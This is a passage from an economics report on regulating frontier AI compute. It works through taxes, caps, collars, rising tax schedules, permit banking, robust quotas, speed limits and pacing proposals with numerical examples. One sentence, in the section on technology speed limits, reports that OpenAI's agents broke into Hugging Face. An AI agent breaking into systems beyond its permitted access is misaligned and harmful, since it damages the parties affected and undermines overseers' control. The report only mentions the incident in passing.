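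If the two prices are equal, a collar works like a tax at that rate. If the lower price is zero and the upper one is prohibitive, it works like an ordinary cap. Because a collar can reproduce either policy, the best collar does at least as well as the best tax or the best cap.

A cap with a minimum and maximum permit price, called a collar, often does better than a tax or a cap alone. In the earlier example with shallow damage, the best amount of compute was 10.4 units if compute proved more valuable than expected and 8.8 if it proved less valuable. The cap of 9.6 units lost $800,000 on average and the tax lost $50,000. If the regulator instead issues 9.6 permits with a minimum price of $4.4 million and a maximum of $5.2 million, the firm buys 0.8 extra units when compute is more valuable and leaves 0.8 unused when it is less valuable, so it reaches the best amount both times. In the steep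 case, issuing two permits with prices between about $18.3 million and $21.7 million also reaches the best amount both times. That collar is wider, which makes it closer to a pure cap. With many possible shocks instead of two, a collar would still leave some error.

### Valves and floors in carbon markets

Pizer circulated his carbon simulations in 1997 and published them in 2002. They included a cap with a safety valve, and the best version of it gained only about $2 billion more than the best tax, an improvement of roughly 0.5 percent. The valve was much more useful when the cap was badly chosen. Pizer tested it on the target of holding emissions at their 1990 level:

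| Price of extra permits ($ per ton of carbon) | Expected gain over no policy ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 181 |
| 20 | 272 |
| 50 | 146 |
| 100 | −287 |
| No extra permits | −3,359 |

At a price of $100, there was barely a one in four chance that firms would buy any extra permits in 2010. The valve still removed more than 90 percent of the expected loss, because most of the loss came from the few cases where the cap was extremely expensive.

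Pizer also thought a valve would make a cap more credible. Governments would probably abandon a cap that became extremely expensive, and firms that expected this might delay research or keep old plants running to make their costs look high. With a valve, they would gain nothing by doing so, because they would still pay the set price for each extra permit.

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market run by states in the northeastern US, has used both a price floor and a safety valve. From September 2010 to December 2012, every auction closed at the minimum price, which was between $1.86 and $1.93 a ton, because emissions were far below the cap. In September 2011, buyers took only about 7.5 million of the 42 million permits on offer. The states then tightened the cap and created a yearly reserve of extra permits to sell if the price reached a set trigger. In March 2014, the price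 reached $4 and they sold the entire reserve of 5 million permits, which added about 5 percent to that year's cap of 91 million tons. In September 2015, when the trigger was $6, they sold all 10 million permits in that year's reserve. Once a reserve was gone, the price could rise above the trigger, and the September 2015 auction closed at $6.02.

### Guarding a threshold

A safety valve suits carbon because the harm from an extra ton hardly depends on how many tons came before it. When there is a threshold, the harm from an extra unit depends heavily on how many came before. Suppose a firm's marginal private benefit is 24 + θ − 2q, in millions of dollars, where θ is +4 or −4 with equal odds. The regulator knows that marginal damage is $5 million for each unit up to ten and $50 million for each unit beyond ten. The best amount is ten units when θ is +4 and 7.5 when θ is −4.

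In the last two columns, compute is even more valuable than the regulator thought possible (θ = +6). The best amount is still ten units.

| Policy (prices in $ million) | Units if θ = +4 | Units if θ = −4 | Average loss ($ million) | Units if θ = +6 | Loss if θ = +6 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of 5 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 32.6 | 12.5 | 106 |
| Best tax alone (8) | 10 | 6 | 1.1 | 11 | 41 |
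| Best cap alone (9.5 units) | 9.5 | 9.5 | 2.9 | 9.5 | 2.8 |
| Cap of 7.5 units with a safety valve at 8 | 10 | 7.5 | 0 | 11 | 41 |
| Tax of 5 with a cap of ten units | 10 | 7.5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A tax of $5 million is the right price for the first ten units but lets the firm cross the threshold when compute is valuable. A tax of $8 million prevents this but holds the firm back too much when compute is less valuable. A cap alone has to be a compromise between the two cases. With both the $5 million tax and a cap of ten units, the tax determines the amount when compute is less valuable, and the cap determines it when compute is more valuable.

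The safety valve also loses nothing when θ is +4 or −4. At +6, however, the firm uses it to buy an eleventh unit, which is worth $9 million to the firm and does $50 million of harm. A valve allows more compute when demand is highest, which may also be when compute is most dangerous if private gains and dangers rise together. A valve priced for ordinary conditions therefore defeats a cap meant to keep compute below a threshold. A price floor does not have this problem, because it can only reduce the compute that firms use under the cap. An AI regulator could create one by auctioning a fixed number of compute permits and refusing to sell any below a minimum price.

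A valve would be safe in this example if each extra permit cost $50 million, the full harm from each unit beyond ten. For a global catastrophe, the corresponding price could be more than any lab would pay, so no lab would buy extra permits. A limited reserve like that of the northeastern states would also be safe if the cap and the reserve together stayed below the threshold.

An AI cap without a valve gives no protection against extreme costs like those Pizer found for carbon. Whether to give up that protection depends on how likely the threshold is. When θ is +4, the cap of ten rules out 1.5 units that would be useful if marginal damage stayed at $5 million, at a cost of $2.25 million. If the threshold is real, leaving out the cap costs $65.25 million. Adding the cap to the tax is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a threshold at ten units is more than about one in 30.

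The regulator may also be wrong about where the threshold is. If there were a one in nine chance that damage jumped at nine units instead of ten, the regulator should lower the cap to nine, because the tenth unit is worth $9 million to the firm when θ is +4 but would cause $10 million in expected harm.

### A tax that follows the damage curve

The tax of $5 million with a cap of ten works so well because it nearly matches the damage curve. Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that a regulator should match the whole curve with a tax rate that rises with the amount of activity. In the example, the rate would be $5 million per unit up to ten and $50 million per unit beyond that. They point out that an ordinary cap is equivalent to a tax schedule with a rate of zero up to the limit and a prohibitive rate above it. A schedule that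 follows expected harm should do better than a cap, which ignores expected harm on both sides of the limit.

Their proof is short. Let T(q) be the total tax on q units, and set it equal to expected harm, E[D(q)]. A firm that knows θ chooses q to maximise

B(q, θ) − T(q).

A regulator who also knew θ would maximise the same expression, B(q, θ) − E[D(q)]. The firm therefore chooses the q that the regulator would have chosen, even though the regulator never learns θ. This also works when the harm is uncertain, as long as the regulator uses the expected harm. If harm and private value are correlated, the best schedule changes somewhat, but Kaplow and Shavell say it still does better than a cap.

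On this view, Weitzman's result depends on restricting the tax to a single rate for simplicity. Kaplow and Shavell reply that people already look up their income tax in a table with several rates. They add that a schedule of rates requires less information than the best single tax or cap, because the regulator has to estimate only the harm and not the range of possible values of θ.

The scheme is harder to run when harm depends on the combined activity of several firms. Each firm's tax rate must then depend on the total, which nobody knows until the end of the period. Kaplow and Shavell expect firms to learn to predict the rate, much as they predict the prices of their supplies. They also describe permits with rising fees that would avoid the problem. In the example, the regulator would issue ten permits that cost $5 million each to use and others that cost $50 million each. Firms would trade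 them, and if θ were +4, the cheaper permits would sell for $3 million each on top of the fee.

Giving each firm its own rising schedule would be simpler, but *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington, 2010) notes that firms would then face different rates for the same harm. If one lab pays $8 million for its last unit of compute and a smaller lab pays $4 million, moving some compute from the smaller lab to the larger one would produce more value from the same total. This objection matters less if the danger comes from the size of each training run rather than the industry's total compute, because a larger run should then face a higher rate, as it would under Zvi's proposed training tax.

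A more serious difficulty for AI is that the regulator has to know the damage curve, including the part that no lab has reached. Suppose the regulator in the example thinks each unit beyond ten does $9 million of harm, when it does $50 million. If θ is +6, the firm uses 10.5 units and the loss is about $20 million. A hard cap of ten would have prevented this. To set that cap, the regulator has to know where the threshold is and that crossing it is never worthwhile, but not how much harm crossing it would do.

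The government must also be able to collect the tax. A tax due after a training run would have the same weakness as liability, since a lab cannot pay more than its assets. The government could demand payment before the run, but if the expected harm were greater than the lab's assets, the tax would in effect be a ban.

### Changing the policy after news arrives

A regulator who starts with the wrong number of permits can change it later. Kaplow and Shavell suggest issuing more whenever the permit price is above marginal harm, and fewer whenever it is below. Near a threshold, this rule could lead the regulator to issue too many permits. With ten permits and no tax in the example, the permit price is $8 million when θ is +4. A regulator who judged the harm from experience would estimate it at only $5 million per unit and issue more permits, and the firm would cross the threshold.

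If firms can save permits or borrow them from later years, an expected change in the cap affects the price immediately. Suppose marginal damage is $40 million per unit and firms expect the regulator to adjust the number of permits next year so that they sell for that price. A firm with a spare permit would not sell it for much less than $40 million today, because it could save the permit and sell it next year. If a widely reported accident then shows that the damage is $60 million, firms expect a tighter cap, and today's price rises to about $60 million before the regulator acts. A tax would stay at $40 million until the government changed it.

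Pizer and Prest, in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, show that a government can use these expectations to achieve the best outcome in every period, which a tax fixed between updates cannot do. For climate policy, they estimate that permits firms can trade over time are worth $2 billion more over five years than a tax. But if politics also drives the updates, a tax can again be better. The choice then depends on how large the political surprises are compared with real news about costs and benefits, rather than on the relative slopes.

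This result requires firms to predict what the government will do and the government to predict how firms will respond. Weitzman objected that it relies on a much stronger assumption about human rationality than his own model did. The assumption would be particularly strong for AI, because governments have no record of setting compute caps that labs could learn from. Labs might also expect the government to loosen a cap as soon as a foreign rival caught up, and permits would then be too cheap from the start.

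### Saving compute permits

Weitzman's 2018 paper studied saving and borrowing permits, usually called banking and borrowing, without such updates. In his model, a regulator sets policy for two periods at once, and firms know from the start how valuable the activity will be in each. Firms move permits to the period where the permits are worth more, but the total across both periods stays fixed.

One might expect this flexibility to make permits the best policy, but Weitzman found that it always puts them between a fixed tax and a fixed cap. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the shocks in the two periods, permits that firms can bank and borrow do better than fixed yearly caps by

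E[(θ₂ − θ₁)²](c − d)/(4c²).

When the two shocks are independent and equally variable, banking's advantage over the same caps without banking is exactly half the tax's. In the earlier shallow case, the tax gains $1.5 million over two periods and banking gains $750,000. In the steep case, the tax loses $8 million and banking loses $4 million. Banking saves firms money by letting activity vary between periods, but that variation is costly when marginal damage is steep. If the same shock hits both periods, firms have no reason to move permits between them, so banking changes nothing.

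The ranking is different when harm depends only on the total over both periods. Banking is then always better than fixed yearly caps, and it is also better than a tax if damage is steep. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* similarly recommends banking for pollutants that accumulate but not for those that do harm only when emitted.

Letting labs bank permits for later years is riskier with compute than with carbon, even though some of what AI leaves behind also accumulates. Carbon permits can move between years because a ton of carbon does roughly the same harm in either year, but a unit of compute can do more harm later if algorithms are improving quickly. Suppose efficiency triples each year and a regulator wants to hold the industry to ten units of effective compute a year, measured by the first year's methods. It issues ten permits in the first year, 3.3 in the second and 1.1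 in the third. If labs save five permits from the first year until the third, they will have 6.1 permits that year, enough for 55 units of effective compute instead of ten.

Labs would have a strong reason to save permits, because each one would cover nine times as much effective compute after two years. The race to be first would push them to use their permits sooner, but a lab that was already behind might save for one very large run. If the danger came from the largest run, saving permits would help that lab cross the threshold while the industry stayed within its total allowance.

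The regulator could make saved permits lose two thirds of their value each year. The five saved permits would then cover five units of effective compute in the third year, bringing that year's total to 15. The total across the three years would be preserved, but the third year would still exceed its limit of ten. If ten units was the threshold, the permits would have to expire at the end of each year, or the regulator would need a separate limit on each training run.

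Borrowing permits lets labs use compute sooner, which leaves less time for safety research before the most dangerous runs. It also works only if labs repay what they borrow. A lab that expected either to win the race or to go bankrupt might borrow as many permits as it could, since it could easily afford to replace them if it won and would never have to if it went bankrupt.

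## Regulating when firms learn more than the regulator

A tax schedule that follows expected harm lets a firm act on what it knows about the value of compute. But the regulator still has to estimate the harm, and a lab may learn how dangerous its technology is long before anyone else. If the lab wants to go further than the regulator would allow, it has little reason to report the danger.

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study a regulator who does not know what the firm will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything at all. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful. As the firm develops the technology, for example by training larger models, it privately revises its estimate of which is true and decides whether to continue. Development is irreversible. Whatever the evidence, the firm wants to develop the technology at least as far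 as the regulator does.

### A fee, then a hard limit

The regulator in the model judges each policy by how well it does if the firm learns in whatever way is worst for that policy. By this standard, the best policy charges the firm a fixed fee to take part, then lets it develop up to a hard quota at no further charge.

An invented example shows why. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a technology is beneficial. Each unit of development earns the firm $10 million if it is and loses the firm $10 million if it is not. A harmful technology developed to level l also does l² million dollars of harm to others. Without learning anything, the firm expects to earn $6 million per unit, and the expected harm is 0.2l². The best quota maximises

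6l − 0.2l²,

which gives 15 units. The fee is the firm's whole expected profit at that point, $90 million. Expected harm is $45 million, so the public comes out $45 million ahead.

Learning by the firm can only improve this outcome. If the firm discovered after five units that the technology was harmful, it would stop, because continuing would lose it money. Expected harm would fall from $45 million to $5 million, and the firm would already have paid the fee. No other rule can guarantee the public more than $45 million, because the firm may learn nothing, and then $45 million is the most any rule can achieve.

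A charge for each unit below the quota could make this worse, because the firm might abandon a project the regulator would want it to continue. The fixed fee raises money without affecting when the firm stops. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the same kind of rule is still best if the firm decides how much to spend on learning, or if the regulator is also unsure how much the firm stands to gain. They compare it to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under relaxed rules within set limits. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted some form of sandbox for financial technology.

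The regulator still needs an initial estimate of the danger, and the quota is very sensitive to it. In the example, the quota is 2.5 units if the technology has a 60 percent chance of being beneficial, 15 units if the chance is 80 percent, and 40 units if it is 90 percent.

### How optimism defeats a tax

If the regulator instead uses a tax of $8 million per unit, the firm will develop the technology only if it thinks the technology is more than 90 percent likely to be beneficial. If an early test raises the firm's estimate from 80 to 95 percent, the firm will develop the technology as far as it can. At 1,000 units, the tax raises $8 billion, but expected harm is $50 billion. The gap keeps growing with further development, so there is no limit to how badly the tax can fail. A tax above $10 million per unit would prevent this, but it would also stop the firm from developing a technology that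 everyone knew to be safe.

Confidence can also build slowly while no disasters occur. In the next table, a harmful technology has a 20 percent chance of revealing itself with each unit of development. The damage it could do starts at $100 million and grows by 30 percent with each unit.

| Units without a disaster | Chance that the technology is harmful | Damage if it is harmful | Expected damage ($ million) |
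|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $100 million | 20 |
| 10 | 2.6% | $1.4 billion | 36 |
| 20 | 0.29% | $19 billion | 55 |
| 50 | 0.0004% | $50 trillion | 178 |

The firm is right to become more confident, but expected damage rises because the possible disaster grows faster than its probability falls. A fixed tax per unit eventually falls far short of that damage. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the worst case is similar for a wide range of policies, including a linear tax. The firm learns nothing at first. Then bad news becomes just likely enough that its absence leaves the firm barely willing to continue. They call this weak optimism because a regulator with the same evidence would stop.

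A tax that rises steeply enough does not fail in this way, because at some level the firm will prefer to stop. A hard quota is the extreme case of such a tax. Kaplow and Shavell's objection that a cap ignores expected harm is weaker when the firm's private learning can make a smoother tax schedule fail badly.

### What the quota costs when the firm does learn

Planning for the worst case can sacrifice a lot of benefit when the worst case does not happen. The table compares the quota of 15 with no quota, assuming the firm in the first example could develop at most 100 units. It gives the expected net benefit to the firm and everyone else combined.

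| What the firm learns | Quota of 15 units ($ million) | No limit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | −1,400 |
| The truth, after ten units | 80 | 760 |

If the firm will learn after ten units whether the technology is harmful, it will stop a harmful one by itself. The quota then prevents no harm and costs $680 million in expected benefits. A regulator who weighed the two cases by their probabilities would drop the quota if the firm had more than a 68 percent chance of learning the truth, while one who looked only at the worst case would keep it even at 99 percent.

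Worst-case planning is easier to defend when the possible harm is larger. If the harm were ten times as large at every level, the quota would fall to 1.5 units, and the regulator could justify dropping the quota only if it were 97 percent sure that the firm would learn the truth. But the quota would also prevent the firm from learning, because it would stop the firm long before the tenth unit.

Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that real regulators have some idea of how firms learn. They suggest that the best policy for those beliefs may be too hard to compute, and that a simple robust rule may also do well on average. They also show that a regulator who learns something, but less than the firm, should adjust the quota as its own evidence changes. It should not adjust the quota in response to the firm's assurances, because a firm that wants a looser quota will report good news whatever it has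 learned.

### A limit on speed

Some of a technology's dangers become visible only when people use it, and others become clearer with time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a firm that learns in both ways.

Suppose a firm can put up to 100 units of a technology into use over two years, and nobody can withdraw them later. There is an 80 percent chance that the technology is beneficial, in which case each unit produces $10 million a year. Otherwise, each unit does $30 million of damage a year. Putting all 100 units into use at once has an expected value of $400 million. If a year of study would reveal whether the technology is harmful, waiting and then using all the units only if they are safe has an expected value of $800 million. If people can learn this only from use, and a year with one unit is enough, starting with one unit and adding the other 99 only if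 it proves safe has an expected value of $796 million.

A firm that bears only a third of the damage would not wait in either case. It expects $12 million from each unit it uses immediately and $8 million from each unit it holds back until it knows the truth.

An adaptive speed limit corrects this by capping how far the firm may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and revises the cap as evidence arrives. The firm pays nothing below the cap and can scale up more slowly if its private information gives it reason to worry. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst case across all the ways the firm might learn. Their result also holds when the regulator does not know exactly how much more the firm gains, or how much less harm it bears, than society does.

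Several other rules do equally well in the worst case, but most of them are not time-consistent, meaning the regulator may later want to replace them. For example, the firm might slow down or rush ahead to influence the next rule, or evidence might rule out the danger that justified a charge. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that is both robust and time-consistent. Time consistency would be useful for AI, because labs might ignore a limit that they expected the government to abandon. But the proof assumes that the regulator's goals stay the same, and an election can change them.

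The results depend heavily on irreversibility, so they apply better to published model weights than to systems that a developer can switch off. In the example, if a regulator could withdraw a harmful system after one year, using all 100 units at once would be worth $1,000 million, more than any delay. The regulator must also be able to observe how far the technology has advanced and enforce the limit. If AI brings large benefits to outsiders, as Albrecht argues, firms might want less development than society does, a case the model rules out.

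Koh and Sanguanmoo do not specify where the limits should be or how to enforce them. To them, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal. Their paper is dated June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In their earlier model, firms are dangerous because they too grow more confident when no disaster has happened.

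### When society learns along with firms

Other economists assume that firms and the government learn together. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) model a technology that many sectors could adopt. Evidence about its dangers arrives over time, no matter how many people use the technology. Waiting therefore reveals more about the dangers, and the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. Firms adopt it too quickly when they do not bear all the harm it causes.

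Taxing every sector at the same rate helps but generally does not produce the best outcome. Suppose an AI system is worth $30 million in biological research, where its expected harm is $50 million, and $20 million in advertising, where its expected harm is $5 million. A tax high enough to keep it out of biological research would also keep it out of advertising. The government would need different tax rates for the two sectors, or a ban in biological research alone.

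*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans 2025) changes the assumption about learning. If people discover harms only by using AI, slow adoption also delays the discovery. This generally favors faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible. The two papers differ mainly in where they assume the evidence comes from, and the source may vary from one danger to another. Widespread use might reveal that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, but it would be a dangerous way to discover that a model can help someone start a pandemic.

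Gans also considers liability, but Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that liability only partly removes the conflict between the firm and society because a firm can pay only so much.

### Fixing the risk or fixing the dates

Sometimes neither the lab nor the regulator knows a crucial fact. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan studies a regulator who wants to promise both that monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that development will fall no more than a year behind its full-speed schedule. The regulator wants to limit the delay because a longer one might let a foreign rival catch up. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

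In the model, a lab divides its compute among customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies the hazard of every later model by e⁻ˢ. If the final model would have a hazard of h without that knowledge, and the ceiling is c, the lab needs

S ≥ ln(h/c).

In Gan's scenario, h is 2.82 a month and c is 0.0492, so the hazard has to fall by a factor of about 57, which requires a stock of 4.05. With all its compute in safety research, the lab adds at most 0.236 a month, so it needs at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may take 30 with the permitted delay, so keeping both promises looks possible. But if safety research were half as productive, the lab would need more than 34 months, and no policy could keep both. Keeping both might be possible only if productivity is at least 57 percent of the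 scenario's value.

Under one policy that works, the lab spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original development schedule a year late. Because compute quadruples during that year, the lab can do the same capability research with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the scenario's value. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results do not settle whether any policy would work.

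At the 69 percent bound, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the original scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years and receive no services for the first 30 months. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the scenario's value, a different policy would also leave a risk of about 8 percent, but customers would lose only 4.1 percent of the value.

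These percentages depend on judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, including the 18 months, the 75 percent and the year of permitted delay, and are not estimates of what would happen. The example also supposes that a system of risk limits could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan treats those limits as a one-year pause and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause gives the same reduction. Other forecasts are much lower. In surveys Gan cites, the median AI researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 to 10 percent.

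The ceiling alone does not guarantee a chance of catastrophe as low as 8 percent. If hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance would be 77 percent. The policy does better because its hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time.

A risk ceiling limits hazard only if the regulator lets the delay vary, and the delay could be long. If productivity is half what the scenario assumes, the version Gan simulates delays development by 25 months instead of 12, and if it is a quarter, by 52 months. A rule that fixes how the lab divides its compute keeps the dates the same, so the risk varies instead.

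Slowing down can increase the risk if safety research achieves nothing, because the lab spends longer operating dangerous models. The table gives the change in the chance of catastrophe in that case.

| Rule | Change if safety research achieves nothing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Capability research limited to 7.7 percent of compute | +5.4 |
| Capability research may use only models at least 21 months old | +16.8 |
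| One-year pause at the start, then normal research | −4.7 |

The early pause reduces risk because compute keeps growing during it, so the lab later moves through the most dangerous stages faster. This assumes that moving twice as fast at most doubles the monthly danger of advancing. If it more than doubles that danger, the pause could increase the risk.

### The 2026 pacing proposals as instruments

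According to Gan, Dario Amodei argues in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slower progress could allow a year or two for safety work. He also thinks today's models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right, a strict risk ceiling would cause less delay, but his argument does not include a number that a regulator could use. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that the essay calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. The evaluators could supply much of the information that a pacing rule needs.

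The AI Futures Project describes four options in more detail, all of which are limits on activity or risk. It mentions taxes and subsidies only in a list of other possible mechanisms.

| Option | What it fixes | What can vary | What someone must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | No compute for training or research | Efficiency gains from human researchers | That no compute improves models |
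| Compute floors | At least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Risk, and total compute | How the company uses its compute, and what it publishes |
| Model lag | AI research uses only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Risk, and the amount of research | Which models help with research |
| Risk threshold | Less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month | The pace of development | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it |

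Auditors enforcing the compute floors would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, and a lab could easily mislabel its projects. The AI Futures Project would instead require labs to publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A lab that used this compute to improve its models would then pay the whole cost and share the findings with its competitors. But publication could make the research less useful, because a lab might avoid testing its best methods if it had to reveal them. The group therefore suggests starting with a floor of about 5 percent.

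Fixed shares also tend to slow development at the wrong time, adding most of the delay early, when models are less dangerous. A risk threshold would slow labs most when the danger was high. A model lag has more effect later, and it slows development most if AI greatly speeds up AI research.

The AI Futures Project considers the risk threshold the best option in principle, but it is the hardest to observe. Assessors would need the same access as employees. Their judgments would be subjective, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder under a compute rule that applied equally to everyone. The threshold is also very permissive. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would together have about a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within 17 months.

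Rules about compute shares depend on accurate records of how companies use their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job that runs on their chips, including who started it, how long it ran, and which model or data it used. Each company would then use AI and human reviewers to separate capability research from everything else. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capability research. The company would also estimate how much compute sat idle.

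Every two weeks or so, a company would publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capability research. An outside auditor would check the report. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry real legal liability, because executives might then investigate their own companies more carefully. They concede that the basic system is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent.

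In one illustration, pacing reduces capability research's share of a lab's compute from 66 to 20 percent. If quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, as Gan assumes, this would slow research by about 45 percent. If the lab secretly used another 6 percent of its total compute, research would still be about 37 percent slower. Growth in total compute would be a bigger problem. If it doubled every six months, a lab that kept to the 20 percent limit would have as much compute for capability research after about ten months as it had before the rule.

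## Effects on innovation in efficiency and safety

A limit or a tax on compute gives labs a reason to look for methods that need less of it. Over several years, the methods they find could matter more than the initial cut in activity. Since the 1970s, economists have compared how different policies, mostly on pollution, encourage innovation.

### Innovation under a tax and under permits

Suppose each of many factories emits eight units of pollution, and cutting x units costs a factory $x² million. New equipment would halve that cost. Under a tax of $8 million per unit, a factory with the old equipment cuts four units and pays $48 million in total, of which $32 million is tax. With the new equipment, it cuts all eight units for $32 million. The equipment is therefore worth $16 million to the factory, no matter how many others install it.

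Suppose the regulator instead auctions four permits per factory. The permits sell for $8 million each at first. As factories install the equipment, they need fewer permits and the price falls, reaching $4 million once every factory has it. The last factory to install the equipment gains only $4 million. Innovation under permits therefore reduces the reward for further innovation.

In 1989, the economists Milliman and Prince ranked auctioned permits first for encouraging new technology, followed by taxes and subsidies, with free permits and emission standards last. Requate (2005), in *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments*, explains that they assumed every firm would adopt the technology and then compared the whole industry's savings. Those savings include cheaper permits, which give a factory no reason to adopt the technology because it benefits from them either way.

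| Policy | Saving per factory if all install ($ million) | Gain to the last factory that installs ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Auctioned permits | 24 | 4 |
| Tax | 16 | 16 |
| Free permits | 8 | 4 |
| Standard of four units per factory | 8 | 8 |

The first column of numbers reproduces Milliman and Prince's ranking, and the second shows the incentive that Requate considers relevant. If the equipment costs $6 million, every factory installs it under the tax or the standard, but only about 63 percent do under permits. Free and auctioned permits give the same incentive, because a factory gains as much by selling a spare permit as by not having to buy one.

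Firms can invest too much in innovation as well as too little. In *On the Incentives Created by Policy Instruments to Adopt Advanced Abatement Technology*, Requate and Unold find that if the regulator set the policy before the technology existed, firms invest too much in it under a tax and too little under permits. When cutting pollution becomes cheaper, the best amount of pollution falls. If marginal damage rises with pollution, the harm from the last unit falls too, so the old tax is too high and the old number of permits is too large. According to Requate, taxes and permits are almost equivalent if the regulator anticipates the technology or adjusts the policy afterward.

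Fischer, Parry and Pizer find in *Instrument Choice for Environmental Protection When Technological Innovation is Endogenous* that taxes, auctioned permits and free permits can each do significantly better than the other two in some circumstances. Permits do better relative to taxes as the marginal damage curve gets steeper, much as in Weitzman's rule.

Most of these results assume many small firms, but only a few labs train the most advanced AI models. A large lab that found a way to use less compute would lower the permit price for its rivals and help them expand. In one model that Requate reviews, this effect makes firms innovate less under permits, while a fixed limit on each firm doesn't discourage innovation in this way.

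Innovation also affects the slopes in Weitzman's formula. The formula takes c as given, but firms partly choose it when they buy equipment. *Prices vs. Quantities with Endogenous Cost Structure* (Storrøsten, 2014) models firms that choose equipment after the regulator sets the policy but before they know their costs. Under a fixed price, they choose equipment that lets them respond too strongly to surprises, because they ignore the costs that swings in the total quantity impose on everyone else. Under tradable quantities, the total is fixed, so firms choose the best equipment for society. Either policy can lead to more investment than the other.

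In a simple calculation for the European Union's 2020 climate target, Storrøsten found that tradable quantities produced 1.2 percent more expected welfare than a price, though he cautions against giving this figure too much weight. A similar problem could arise for AI if taxed labs arranged to rent extra chips at short notice, which would lower c. In the earlier case with steep damage, the tax did $4 million worse than the cap when c was 2, and would do $18 million worse if c were 1.

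### Getting more from each unit of compute

Effective compute is E = A × q, where A is algorithmic efficiency and q is the compute a lab uses. If effective compute is worth V(E) to the lab, a lab that pays a tax of t per unit chooses q to maximise

V(Aq) − tq.

A lab that pays a tax of t per unit of compute chooses the quantity q at which V′(E) × A = t, where A is its efficiency, E = Aq is its effective compute, and V(E) is the value it gets from E. A one percent rise in A is then worth about one percent of the lab's tax bill, tq. The same formula applies under a cap if t is the permit price or, without trading, the value to the lab of one more unit of compute.

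In the report's first example, the firm used six units under either a $40 million tax or a cap of six. The next table shows what happens if the firm's algorithms become 10 percent more efficient and both its benefit and the harm to others depend on effective compute. The table leaves out chip costs.

| | Before | After, under the tax | After, under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used | 6 | 5.8 | 6 |
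| Effective compute | 6 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Firm's gain ($ million) | – | 22.5 | 22.2 |
| Added expected harm ($ million) | – | 14.9 | 24.9 |

Under the tax, an inspector would see the firm using less compute even though the danger had risen. Society ends up slightly worse off in both cases because $8.6 million of the taxed firm's gain is tax revenue the government loses. A better filter reduces a factory's harmful emissions, but a lab that improves its algorithms can use any chips and electricity it saves to build a more capable and more dangerous model.

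A charge on assessed risk would reward safety work directly. If each of the six units has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $40 trillion catastrophe, the lab owes $240 million. A safety method that halved the risk would save the lab $120 million. Under a tax or cap on compute, the same method would save it nothing, and the compute used to develop the method would itself be taxed or count toward the cap. The charge depends on reliable assessors, as do Christoph's risk-weighted permits. The price of those permits would also fall as good methods spread, which would weaken the incentive to develop new ones.

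### When expensive compute makes AI safer

A compute tax could still affect safety by changing how labs divide their compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs racing to develop a dangerous technology. The "safety tax" in its subtitle is the performance a lab gives up to make its system safe, not a government levy.

Each lab buys compute at the same price and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning the race is its share of the labs' total performance. The winner receives a prize if there is no disaster, and every lab suffers a loss if there is one. With Xₚ units of compute for performance and Xₛ for safety, a lab's performance p and safety s are

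p = BXₚ^β and s = AXₛ^α p^(−θ).

A, B, β and θ follow the paper's notation here and have different meanings elsewhere in the report. Safety s is the odds that the lab avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

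For identical labs, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if

θ > α/β.

If a lab multiplies both kinds of compute by k, its safety changes by a factor of k^(α − θβ). When θβ exceeds α, growth makes the lab less safe, so a price increase that shrinks the lab makes it safer. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a lab with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster halves both kinds of compute. Its chance rises to 92.7 percent if θ is 2 but falls to 88.3 percent if θ is 0.5. In the full model, labs can also change how they divide their compute.

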